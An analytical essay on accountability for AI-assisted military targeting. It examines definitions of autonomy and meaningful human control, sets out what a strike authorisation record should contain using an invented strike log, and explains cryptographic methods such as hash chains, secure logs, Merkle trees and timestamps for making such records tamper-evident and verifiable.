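Even so, Horowitz and Kahn see autonomy as a spectrum and would ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. For the warehouse, the categories correctly establish that a person ordered the attack, which a court would want to know first. The court would then ask what the commander could reasonably have believed about the building, and to answer that it would need to examine the nomination, the summary and probably the threshold.

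### Updating the definitions

Tan wants the Pentagon to update its definitions rather than replace them. Tan first proposes clarifying how they apply to current systems, especially how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group". Tan infers that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but the directive doesn't specify a limit. The second proposal is to prepare for new technology by stating where AI agents fit and which category each weapon system belongs in, depending on how forces use it. Tan also expects networks in which autonomy no longer lies mainly in the individual weapon.

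The first proposal would largely settle the case of the scattered tanks. In the second, Tan identifies the right gap but offers no wording to fill it. Neither would help an investigator find out who chose the threshold for the warehouse, because both only improve the definition of a weapon.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, also saw no need for a broad rewrite. It reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, agreed. Officials were already using terms such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems" that no policy defined. Policy may keep up better in future because the presidential memorandum that ordered the current update also requires annual reviews.

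In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande propose a larger change, which is to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". They argue that the decision to strike increasingly happens in this software, so rules that cover only the munition miss it. They want the United States to experiment with autonomy now rather than slow the technology down, because Russia is already learning from its use in Ukraine.

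They write that their proposal would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, but their definition requires the agent to be able to engage without a person. A program that nominates a warehouse and then waits for a commander to decide can lead to a kill but cannot engage anything, so it seems to fit their explanation but not their definition.

### Appropriate judgment and meaningful control

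Other standards are based on what the person must contribute. The US phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain similarly requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The US phrase is deliberately flexible, and Tan writes that it has no formal or agreed definition. The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise judgment. An outsider with full access to the records could check this part of the requirement, because test reports and a copy of the interface would show whether an operator had the means to exercise judgment. But the records contain no standard for "appropriate" unless someone wrote one down before the strike. Without one, the outsider can only compare what happened with their own opinion of what should have happened.

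"Meaningful human control" became prominent through Article 36, which has called since 2013 for such control over individual attacks. The term's vagueness has helped governments with different positions discuss it. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini try to make it more specific. They want human control to enable a person to prevent unlawful attacks and to make it easier to hold people accountable. They also insist that a moral agent, not a machine, should make decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

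Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think one rule can fit every weapon. The Dutch government had located human control at the planning stage. They find this too permissive, especially for a weapon that operates among civilians, and unhelpful for targets that appear suddenly. But a strict rule for every weapon could rule out defences against incoming rockets. They therefore adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

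1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and engages the target, and a person can abort the attack.
5. A program selects and engages the target without further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could agree on exceptions based on a weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. Level 3 might be acceptable for planned attacks on known military targets, and level 4 for defending crewed ships and bases, as the Phalanx does. Level 5 would never count as meaningful control.

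An outsider could check much of this from logs, which can show the mission, the place and whether the system needed an approval. A reviewer could therefore catch a force that used level 4 to hunt for targets in a town. Other parts of the standard are harder to check. The Bundestag's research service lists understanding the system and being able to intervene effectively among the criteria for meaningful or effective control. A record can show that a stop button worked and that an operator attended a training course, but not what the operator understood.

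The scale also describes only the final choice. If the software offers the commander three buildings and the commander picks the warehouse, the strike is at level 2, which is part of the default. If the software offers only the warehouse and the commander approves it, the strike is at level 3 and needs an exception. A designer could move the strike from level 3 to level 2 by adding two buildings to the screen, without changing the threshold or the training data.

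Governments have not resolved these problems. A draft of the UN experts' report contained specific measures for human judgement and control, and a separate requirement for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep both. Traceability would help an outsider most, because it concerns whether someone can reconstruct what a system did. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down". Governments can also evidently accept the same wording while expecting different things from the operator. Türkiye, according to the UN transcript, put on record that it does not read the references to control as requiring constant direct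 human control throughout a weapon's use.

### Describing each function

A different approach is to replace the single label with a description of how each function is supervised. For every step, from setting the threshold to releasing the weapon, this would include who or what did the work and whether a person checked it or could have changed the result. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the Pentagon, the Red Cross and campaigners all already treat selecting and engaging targets as the critical functions. A description of targeting software only has to add the earlier steps to that list.

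JURIST presents Bullfrog as an example of weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, but describes only how it detects, tracks and aims. A function-by-function description would also have to state who decides that an object is hostile and who fires.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also focus on what systems do. They propose extra oversight for any military system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with or without human supervision. Their criteria would cover the nomination software and help a regulator decide which systems to examine, but an investigator also needs to know how people and software divided the work in a particular strike.

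This approach is the easiest of the three for an outsider to check, because each entry is a factual claim that they can compare with a log, if the system recorded the step. However, the description is long, and a force could pad it with people doing trivial jobs. It also does not settle how much of the work a person ought to have done, so states still need a standard such as Amoroso and Tamburrini's. A record that an officer checked a summary does not prove that the officer read it carefully.

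Investigators can use the three categories for the release and describe everything else function by function. The table below does this for the warehouse, assuming the low threshold and a commander who had time for 40 nominations.

| Function | In, on or out of the loop | Function-by-function description |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Not covered | An engineer at the supplier chose the low setting months earlier, and the commander did not know |
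| Nominating the building | Not covered | Software nominated 145 of 10,000 buildings, and nobody reviewed the rest |
| Ranking the nominations | Not covered | Software ranked the warehouse 12th, and staff could have re-sorted the list but did not |
| Writing the recommendation and justification | Not covered | An AI agent drafted both, and an analyst corrected one date |
| Estimating civilian harm | Not covered | Software searched for homes and schools nearby, and a targeting officer confirmed the result |
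| Approving the attack | In the loop | The commander reviewed 40 nominations and approved 30, including the warehouse |
| Releasing the bomb | In the loop | The pilot released it on the commander's approval, without seeing the original images |
| Stopping the attack | Not covered | The commander could recall the aircraft until release, but nobody could stop the bomb afterwards |

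## What an authorisation is and what its record must contain

The commander in the warehouse example reviewed 40 nominations and approved 30. Each of those approvals was an authorisation, which has six elements:

- an identified person, rather than a console or a unit
- an authority that is valid for this kind of strike at this moment
- a specified object and scope, meaning what the person permits others to attack, where, with which weapons and on what conditions
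- the information available to the person at the time
- a deliberate act that permits the attack
- a time when the permission takes effect and a time when it expires

The information has a different role from the other elements. A commander who approves a strike without opening the file has still authorised it, because otherwise commanders could escape responsibility by not looking. The record must still include the information, because the lawfulness of the approval may depend on it.

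*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, sets a stricter standard. It would require commanders to hold fire unless they have enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment". Few commanders who work from software nominations could meet this standard, since software has already processed most of what they see. But the standard governs when a commander may approve a strike, so an approval that breaks it is wrongful but still counts as an approval.

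### Acts that resemble an authorisation

An officer who clicks a notice to clear it from the screen acknowledges an alert without authorising anything. If the same button also approves strikes, the log does not show which the officer meant to do.

A supervisor who lets a veto window close has not authorised the engagement, because authorising requires an act. With an on-the-loop system, the authorisation came earlier, when someone put the system into a mode that fires unless vetoed. An investigator therefore needs to know who chose that mode.

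Operating the weapon is a deliberate act, but the pilot who bombed the warehouse relied on the commander's permission. Gubrud and Altmann distinguish the commander's role from the operator's, although one person may hold both. They require the commander to hold fire if the information is insufficient, and the operator to refuse to use a system that does not give positive control over what it attacks.

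An authorisation must come before the strike it permits. A general may sign for a strike the next morning and accept responsibility for it, but this is a ratification, because nobody can permit something that has already happened. However, staff often have good reason to record a genuine approval late. A commander might approve a strike by radio at 14:02, the bomb might land at 14:05, and a clerk might enter the approval at 14:40. If the log stores only the time of entry, this approval looks the same as a ratification, so the log must also store the time of the decision.

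A software recommendation is not an authorisation, however high its stated confidence. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a workflow in which models produce structured outputs, "not executable commands", and only authorised people can turn them into operational decisions.

### Moving a cursor or saying "Go"

Under US policy, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected its targets, so its classification depends on what counts as selecting. The 2012 directive defined target selection as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged". Gubrud and Altmann objected that this did not settle what the operator has to do. They asked whether the operator must move a cursor over the target's image or, if there is only one candidate, can just say "Go", and whether a conscious decision could be enough with a brain-computer interface.

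In 2023 the US Department of Defense changed the definition to the "identification" of a target "for engagement". This doesn't answer the question and may have made it harder. Determining that something is to be attacked is clearly a decision, but the same directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify potential targets by itself.

Specifying a target and permitting an attack on it are separate acts. An operator who moves a cursor over a truck has specified an object but may only want a closer look. Saying "Go" permits an attack but does not by itself specify a target. The order has a definite object if the screen shows one truck and the system is tracking it, but if the screen shows three trucks, the software has to select one. "Go" can therefore be a complete authorisation only if the object is clear, and an investigator can check this only if the record includes what the screen showed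 and which object the system was tracking.

Even with one truck, the operator has only accepted a choice the software made from everything in the drone's view. Whether to call this "selecting" is partly a matter of taste. The record can avoid the word by stating who or what proposed the truck and who permitted the attack.

Gubrud and Altmann suggest that a treaty might require two unmistakable actions from the operator, one to select the target when there is any ambiguity and another to start the engagement. The system might also have to ask for confirmation. This would take a little time, which a crew defending a ship may not have. Gubrud and Altmann also suggest that the treaty might ban control by brain-computer interface. Such a ban would make sense for record-keeping, because a decision made only in thought is hard to distinguish from a passing thought.

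### Batches, delegation and targets that move

The warehouse commander can authorise 30 attacks with a single click if the list is fixed and identifies each of the 30 buildings. The record must then contain the list as it stood at that moment, because if it only links to a live list, someone could add a building later without approval. If the commander instead approves "every building that scores above 0.9", they have approved a rule that the software uses to supply the targets.

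The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, seems to allow both. It would make a designated commander accountable for each "engagement or class of engagements" involving certain AI-enabled weapons.

A delegated approval is valid only if the person delegating had the authority, could pass it on, and passed on enough to cover the strike. Suppose a general lets a colonel approve strikes with no expected civilian deaths. At 10:00 the estimate for a target is zero, so the colonel may approve the strike. At 10:10 a family arrives next door and the estimate rises to three. The colonel's login and the approval button still work, but the colonel no longer has the authority to approve the strike.

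The Senate bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. That officer could be a general who knows nothing about the target. Naming a senior officer makes it harder to leave all the blame with a junior operator, but the record still needs a separate field for the person who approved the strike.

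In a coalition, it may also be unclear whose rules apply. In a hypothetical case in The Cove, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide on a recommendation from a partner country's model and has to ask over the radio, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The commander's authority may come from several documents. For Australia, *Meaningful human command* (2023) lists targeting permissions, operating parameters, rules of engagement, targeting directives and authorisations. If the record contains only the commander's rank, an investigator has to work out which of these applied.

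Suppose a commander approves an attack on a truck parked at a farm, but by the time the drone arrives the truck is at a market. If the approval was simply for "the truck", it still seems to apply at the market, even though the civilian-harm estimate was for the farm. An approval for a movable target therefore needs an area and an expiry time, and it should lapse if the target leaves the area.

US weapons policy has moved in this direction. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that that directive limited engagements only in time and that the 2023 version adds a geographic limit. The Senate bill would also require a commander's independent review before a system attacked previously unauthorised targets or materially expanded the area.

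The type of target determines what the scope of an authorisation must specify. A US manual described by the Federation of American Scientists divides targets into facilities, individuals, virtual targets, equipment and organisations. A power station stays in place, but a mobile radar can move and a motorised brigade can split up. NATO also counts an area as a target, which the US definition does not. An approval to attack a stretch of riverbank might remain valid after a vehicle parked there has left, so a coalition record should make clear whether the target was the vehicle or the riverbank.

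### The fields of the record

Software can record these elements in fields, mostly while people work. The last two rows link the authorisation to what the weapon did.

| Element | Field | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Login | A personal account, not one that a whole shift shares |
| Authority | Role and delegation | The person's post, the delegating order and its limits, and the rules of engagement |
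| Object and scope | Target and scope | The target's identity, type and location, and the permitted area, weapon and conditions |
| Information | Model version and settings | The exact version, the threshold and the ranking order |
| Information | Input data and their age | The images and reports the software used, and when someone collected each |
| Information | Screen | A copy of what the approver could see |
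| Information | Civilian-harm estimate | The figure, the method and who confirmed it |
| Information | Legal advice | The question, the answer and the time |
| Act | Time spent | When the approver opened the file and when they decided |
| Act | Changes and refusals | Edits to the target or scope, rejections and the reasons |
| Time | Effect and expiry | When the approval began and when it lapsed |
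| Link to the strike | Release command | Who sent it, when, and under which approval |
| Link to the strike | Weapon event | When the weapon fired, and in which mode |

If operators share a login, an investigator has only the duty roster to identify who gave an authorisation. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They suggest storing identity codes in physical keys that the commander and operator must each keep under their control. The weapon would not work without these keys. Since people can lend keys and passwords, Gubrud and Altmann also suggest recording video of the operator's hands on the controls. This would be intrusive, but it would help show who acted if two people were sitting at the same console.

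A version number identifies a model only if the model stays the same. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) discusses systems that continue to learn over time. If such a system learns during operations, "version 4.2" may behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday. Staff would then have to save copies of the model regularly or stop it from learning while it is in use.

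The age of the data can matter more than anything the model does. Sgourdou (2026), relaying a CNN report for HuffPost Greece, writes that US military personnel ignored warnings about old data in a database before US forces struck a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, attributes the strike to a "targeting error" and puts the death toll at 175 or more. If the CNN report is right, the system held information about the data's age, and the next question is who saw the warning.

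An exact copy of the screen can still be misleading if the approver knew something the system didn't. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an AI assistant that helps guard a military camp. The assistant may recommend gathering more information, but the user can bypass it and decide at once, perhaps because a scout has radioed in. An investigator who saw only the screen might think the user had acted without reason. The record therefore needs to include the radio traffic, or at least a line from the user giving the reason.

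Parts of the record take only seconds to make. The Cove proposes that an operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag for where the data came from, and that the commander acknowledge each item by name before approving. A tired commander could do this without thinking, but a recording would at least prove that someone had read out the flag. The Cove also drafts five questions for the legal officer to ask, the last of which is what the commander would ask before authorising if there were ten more seconds. The answer would put the commander's doubts on record before anyone knew how the strike turned out.

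Gubrud and Altmann propose linking the command to the weapon with two recorders, one in the console and one in the weapon. The console would store the time of the engagement command, and the weapon would store the time it fired. If the weapon fired first, the command cannot have caused the firing. This check works only if the two clocks agree. The records also need protection against alteration, and Gubrud and Altmann propose cryptographic hashes for this.

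These fields are much easier to include when a system is designed than to add later. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined how a hypothetical targeting program would pass through the Pentagon's route for buying software. It found no fixed mechanism to verify that meaningful human oversight was technically enabled before the program entered its execution phase. A program could therefore enter that phase before anyone has checked whether its log distinguishes an approval from an acknowledgement.

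### Why rejected nominations must stay in the record

An approval rate is the number of nominations approved divided by the number reviewed. The warehouse commander approved 30 of 40, or 75 per cent. If the staff had deleted the 10 rejected nominations, the rate calculated from the remaining files would be 100 per cent. If they had kept only the files on bombed buildings, an investigator could not tell whether the commander had approved 30 out of 30 nominations or 30 out of 3,000.

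The record must also include the 105 nominations that nobody reviewed. The commander approved 21 per cent of all the software's nominations, but this figure makes the review look much stricter than it was because it counts the unreviewed nominations. A force that publishes an approval rate should say whether it is a share of all nominations or only of those reviewed.

Records of rejections are useful during operations too. If the software nominates a rejected building again a week later, the next commander should know that a colleague turned it down and why. Without that record, the software could keep nominating the building until someone approved it.

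Gubrud and Altmann's scheme keeps a record of each engagement, which suits their aim of checking that a person ordered every attack. These records would not show how often people refuse to authorise an attack, because a refusal produces no engagement. The Senate bill would require records of "human operator actions", which could include refusals, but it ties them to "post-engagement review", so a program manager could read it as requiring records only for strikes that took place.

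### A strike in eleven log entries

The following strike is invented. A general's order, D-6, lets Colonel Brandt approve strikes with no expected civilian deaths.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Detection software, version 4.2, threshold 0.80 | Scores truck T-17 at 0.91 and truck T-18 at 0.83 as rocket launchers, from drone video taken at 09:01 |
| 09:05:20 | Analyst Novak | Rejects T-18 as a water tanker and nominates T-17, noting visible launch tubes |
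| 09:08:45 | Harm-estimate software | Finds no homes within 150 metres, using building data 14 months old, and expects no civilian deaths |
| 09:09:30 | Targeting officer Reyes | Confirms the estimate |
| 09:11:00 | Legal adviser Osei | Advises that the attack is lawful if nobody else is in the yard |
| 09:12:00 | Colonel Brandt | Opens the file on T-17. The saved screen shows the estimate but not the age of the building data |
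| 09:13:35 | Colonel Brandt | Approves one missile against T-17 under order D-6, only in the yard, only if nobody else is there, until 09:30 |
| 09:19:40 | Drone operator Lind | Reports the yard clear and sends the release command |
| 09:19:41 | Drone | Fires the missile |
| 09:20:03 | Drone | Records the impact on T-17 |
| 09:50:00 | Analyst Novak | Assesses the launcher as destroyed and reports two injured civilians in a new house 60 metres away |

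Now suppose that three fields are missing: the delegation order, the copy of the screen and the expiry time.

| Question | Answer from the full log | Answer without the three fields |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the strike? | Brandt | Brandt |
| Did Brandt have the authority? | Yes, under D-6, because the estimate was zero | Unknown |
| Did the screen show that the building data was old? | No | Unknown |
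| Was the approval still in force at release? | Yes, with about ten minutes left | Unknown |
| How long was the file open before Brandt approved the strike? | 95 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Did the weapon fire after a human command? | Yes, one second later | Yes, one second later |
| How many of the software's detections did the analyst reject? | One of two | One of two |

The shortened log still has eleven entries in the right order, so a reader might not notice that anything is missing. But without the copy of the screen, an investigator cannot tell whether Colonel Brandt overlooked a warning or was never shown one, and therefore does not know whether to examine the colonel's conduct or the screen's design.

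The old building data also affected Brandt's authority. If the new house had been in the database, the estimate might have risen above zero, and the decision would then have gone to the general. The full log is enough to establish that Brandt acted within D-6 on the information available and why that information was wrong, but not whether Brandt spent the 95 seconds thinking.

### What "decision logic" can mean for a neural network

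The Senate bill would require records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". Decision logic is the hardest of these to record. When people nominate a target, they can write down their reasons. *Joint Publication 3-60* (US Department of Defense, 2018) refers to the nominating staff's "analytical reasoning", which links a target to the effects the commander wants. An analyst might write that destroying a launcher will stop rocket fire on a bridge. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that makes possible greater use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which recounts reporting by Bloomberg.

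A neural network scores an image by combining the values of its pixels with millions of numbers, called weights, that the network learned in training. The result is a score such as 0.91. "Decision logic" could mean this whole calculation. If the force keeps the weights, the code, the settings and the image, an investigator can repeat the calculation and check that it gives 0.91. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly says that a military tribunal should be able to "re-create what happened" from audit trails and other documentation. But the tribunal could repeat the calculation perfectly and still not know why the network mistook a truck for a launcher, because the network contains no written rule that gives the reason.

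The phrase could also mean the rules around the network, such as nominating anything that scores at least 0.80, removing anything on the no-strike list and sorting the rest by score. The record should include these rules, because people wrote them and can state them in plain language.

A more demanding reading would require an explanation of the score itself. The camp-guarding assistant highlights the movements that contributed most to its threat assessment and shows the number of objects, their speed and their direction. A similar tool might highlight the back of truck T-17. That would suggest which part of the image contributed most to the score, but not what the network had learned to recognise there.

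An investigator with the saved model and image can also test what the score depended on by editing the image. If digitally removing the launch tubes lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.40, the score depended on the tubes. If removing the mud around the truck lowers it just as much, the network may have learned that launchers tend to stand in mud. A good record of inputs and outputs does not itself explain the score, but it makes a later explanation possible if the investigator has the exact model version that the unit used. The investigator cannot run these tests if the model ran on a supplier's servers and the supplier has since deleted that version.

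A language model's written reasons, such as the justification for bombing the warehouse, are easier to read, but they are also outputs and do not prove how the model reached its recommendation.

The 2023 directive calls for technology that is "explainable by" relevant personnel, which Scharre connects with the difficulty of explaining deep neural networks. The Senate bill would require explainability only "to the greatest extent possible". Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI system make the operator's task more complex and can compromise human control. A commander with 90 seconds to decide may be better off without such a dashboard, even though it can help an investigator who has several months.

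*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) argues that a person would need to audit an AI's decision steps and reasoning to vouch for it. Read strictly, this would mean nobody could vouch for the detector that scored T-17. A more practical test, from The Cove's questions for the legal officer, is whether the target is lawful on the verification the force holds "independent of the AI". For T-17, that verification was Novak's observation of the launch tubes. A court could judge whether Brandt's belief about the truck was reasonable from that observation and test results showing how often version 4.2 mistakes tankers for launchers. It would not need to know why the network produced 0.91. If Novak had nominated the truck only because of its score, the record should show that.

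## How records can be protected against alteration and omission

The force that carried out Colonel Brandt's strike also keeps the log of it. One entry shows that the harm estimate relied on building data that was 14 months old. After the report of two injured civilians, someone with administrator access could delete the 1 from 14, making the data appear only 4 months old, and reset the file's modification date. Cryptography can make the log tamper-evident, so that someone who checks it later can detect the change. It cannot prevent the change, because whoever controls a computer can write whatever they like to its disk.

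### Hashes, signatures and chains

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file of any length. Changing a single digit in the file changes the code. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the code or find two files with the same code. An inspector who holds the hash of a strike video can leave the video with the force for years, then check that the file they eventually receive is the same video.

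A hash does not identify anyone, so people also use digital signatures. Suppose Brandt has a private key and a matching public key, both of which are long numbers. The private key stays secret, perhaps on a smart card, and Brandt's computer uses it to compute a signature from the hash of the approval. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that approval. If a clerk changes the expiry time from 09:30 to 10:30, the check fails. But Brandt could destroy the original and sign a new version with the later time, and the new signature would be valid. A signature therefore does not protect the record from the signer or from anyone who has borrowed the signer's card.

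A hash chain makes such a swap harder to hide. The software computes each entry's code from the previous code and the new record, so c(n) = H(c(n−1), r(n)), where c(n) is the nth code, r(n) is the nth record and H is the hash function. The table shows this for four entries from Brandt's log, using invented codes much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original code | Code after someone changes 14 months to 4 |
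|---|---|---|
| Harm estimate, using building data 14 months old | 7c1e | 52a8 |
| Reyes confirms the estimate | b204 | d917 |
| Brandt approves the attack | 19fa | 08cc |
| Lind sends the release command | e63d | 4b71 |

If the administrator changes the first record but leaves the codes alone, anyone who recomputes the first code will notice. But the administrator can also recompute all four codes in a fraction of a second, producing an internally consistent chain that ends in 4b71 instead of e63d. The chain is therefore useful only if someone outside the administrator's control already has e63d.

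*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed linking documents in this way. It compared the problem to dating entries in a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering hard to hide. According to *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020), the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the chain's current hash printed in the New York Times. Publishing the hash in a newspaper makes the chain hard to alter undetected, because a forger would also have to change every surviving copy.

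Haber and Stornetta also suggested that a company could hash every document it produces in a day and have only the day's list time-stamped. An auditor could then detect altered or destroyed documents. This works because the company rarely knows on the day which documents will later incriminate it. A force is often in the same position with its strikes, but sometimes it learns of a mistake within minutes. In Brandt's case, the report of injured civilians came half an hour after the impact. Staff would have 14 hours to edit the log if the force sent its hash codes to an outsider only at midnight, but almost no time if it sent each code within a second.

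### Logs on machines that an enemy may capture

A drone or a forward command post may be out of contact for hours, and an enemy may capture it before it can send its codes to anyone. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed an audit log for machines in this position. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer, for example at headquarters. For each new entry, it does the following:

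1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret key and the type of entry, and encrypts the record.
2. It computes the next code in the hash chain from the previous code, the encrypted record and the entry type.
3. It uses the secret key to compute an authentication code for that chain code, which nobody without the key could produce.
4. It hashes the secret key to get the next one, and destroys the old one.

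The fourth step protects entries written before a drone is captured. An enemy who captures the drone after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot work out the earlier keys from it, so they cannot read or forge the first 500 entries. They can delete them, but headquarters will notice when it next receives the log. A log that closes properly also ends with a special entry, so nobody can cut off the last hour and present the rest as complete.

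Because the encryption key depends on the type of entry, headquarters can give a reader the keys to only some types. An investigator might read the approvals without seeing the intelligence sources.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing can protect entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, because the attacker then controls what it writes. They also note that cryptography can only reveal a deletion, and that preventing one requires hardware that cannot erase entries, such as a printer that logs to paper. *Interesting bit of a quote*, a mailing-list message by Travis H. (2006), quotes Kelsey's caveat that these logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

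Headquarters holds the first key, so it can compute all the later ones and write an entire false log. The design therefore protects a force against the enemy and dishonest crews, but does not protect outside investigators or the public against falsification by the force itself. Schneier and Kelsey describe an extension that would help, in which machines exchange their current codes and write them into each other's logs. If a drone did this with an ally's surveillance aircraft, the drone's owner could not rewrite its log without also changing the ally's.

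### One record among a million

To check a single approval in a hash chain, an inspector may have to work through every entry up to the last code that someone else has kept. With a million secret records, this is slow, and the force would have to reveal far more than the inspector needs. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The software hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the resulting codes in pairs until one code remains, called the root.

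To prove that a record is in the tree, the force supplies the record and the neighbouring code at each level. The inspector combines them step by step and checks that the result equals the root. Each level halves the number of codes, so a proof that one record is among a million needs about 20 codes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The inspector learns nothing about the contents of the other records.

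*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives a worked example with seven records, d0 to d6. To prove that d3 is among them, the holder supplies three codes: one for d2, one covering d0 and d1, and one covering d4 to d6. The inspector hashes d3, combines the result with the three codes in that order, and arrives at the root.

"Certificate Transparency Version 2.0", an experimental internet specification from 2021, describes public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The owner of a web address can watch these logs for certificates they did not request. The specification also defines a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version of a log's hash tree still contains everything in an older version, unchanged and in the same order. For a million records, the proof needs at most 21 hashes. If a military force kept its records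 in such a log, an inspector who copied the root hash in March could check in June that no record from March had been removed or changed.

A dishonest operator can get around this by keeping two trees and showing them to different people. Each tree would pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues leave the remedy outside their specification and advise treating a log as a third party that users have to trust. But inspectors can detect the deception by comparing roots. If a parliamentary committee and an allied government had both copied the root for 1 March, they could compare their copies and see at once whether they differed.

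### Timestamps and clock error

Someone also has to confirm the time of each record. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain et al., 2001) sets out the usual protocol. The force sends a time-stamping authority only the hash of a record, so the authority never sees the record itself. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs the result and sends it back.

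The stamp proves that the record existed by that time, but the record may be older. A memo written in March, for example, can get its first stamp in June. Haber and Stornetta therefore treat a timestamp as evidence only that nobody has backdated the document, unless stamping is part of creating it. Their example is a telephone exchange that cannot process the next call without a code from the previous one. A weapon's software could similarly reject any release command that lacks the code of a stamped approval.

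A dishonest authority could still sign a false time. Linking each stamp to the ones before and after it makes this difficult, because the authority would have to fit the false stamp into a series that other clients already hold. Haber and Stornetta also describe a method without a central authority, in which the record's hash determines which witnesses must sign. A forger would have to keep changing the record until its hash happened to pick only accomplices. If half of the possible witnesses were corrupt and the system required 100 signatures, this would take about 10^30 attempts.

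Even clocks that nobody has tampered with are slightly wrong. Under the protocol, two ordinary time stamps show which event came first only if they differ by more than the sum of the two clocks' possible errors. *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities* (Pinkas, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better, so stamps from two clocks that only just meet this standard must differ by more than two seconds.

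In Brandt's log, the drone fires one second after Lind's release command. If each clock could be wrong by a second, the drone may have fired up to a second before the command. Either more accurate clocks or a hash chain would show which came first. If the drone's record of the shot contains the hash of Lind's command, the command must have existed before the drone wrote that record. The drone would also have to write the record at the moment of firing, since a record written five seconds later could contain the hash of a command issued after the shot.

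### Old seals and new attacks

A completed bank transfer stays valid if someone later breaks the bank's cryptography, but Haber and Stornetta point out that breaking a hash function casts doubt on every timestamp that relied on it. They propose stamping the old timestamps again with a newer method before anyone breaks the old one.

This is now a practical concern. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had called for a faster move to such methods. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move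 to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency wants operators of national security systems to be able to replace one algorithm with another. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that it also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

Courts may need the record of a strike decades later, when a forger might be able to produce a valid-looking digital signature for any officer who served in 2026. An armed force can guard against this by depositing hashes of its records outside its own systems now and renewing their timestamps as cryptographic methods change.

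### The glass-box scheme

In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann combined several of these tools in a method for verifying the treaty they wanted, which would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Verification is difficult because the same drone can be either, depending on its software. An armed force is unlikely to let foreign inspectors read that software, and even if it did, its engineers could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

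They therefore proposed to check each attack afterwards. The records would have to show that a person was in the loop, and being on the loop would not be enough. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, restated the scheme with some additions. It works as follows:

1. The operator's console records the video and other data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The recording runs from just before the selection of the target until shortly after the command to engage. The state keeps it.
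2. A "glass box" at the console stores a hash of the recording and the time of the command. The name is a play on "black box", because everyone may know how its hardware and software work. The hash and the time together form a "use of force identifier".
3. Immediately after the engagement, the console sends this identifier over the communications link to a second glass box on the weapon.
4. The box on the weapon registers the launch or shot and stores its time, together with a hash of the weapon's own data. The state keeps those data too.
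5. Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically, check that the boxes are working and properly installed, and copy the identifiers. Altmann would also allow the body to download them from a national server over a secure channel.
6. Later, the treaty body asks for the recordings of particular attacks and checks them against the hashes it already holds.

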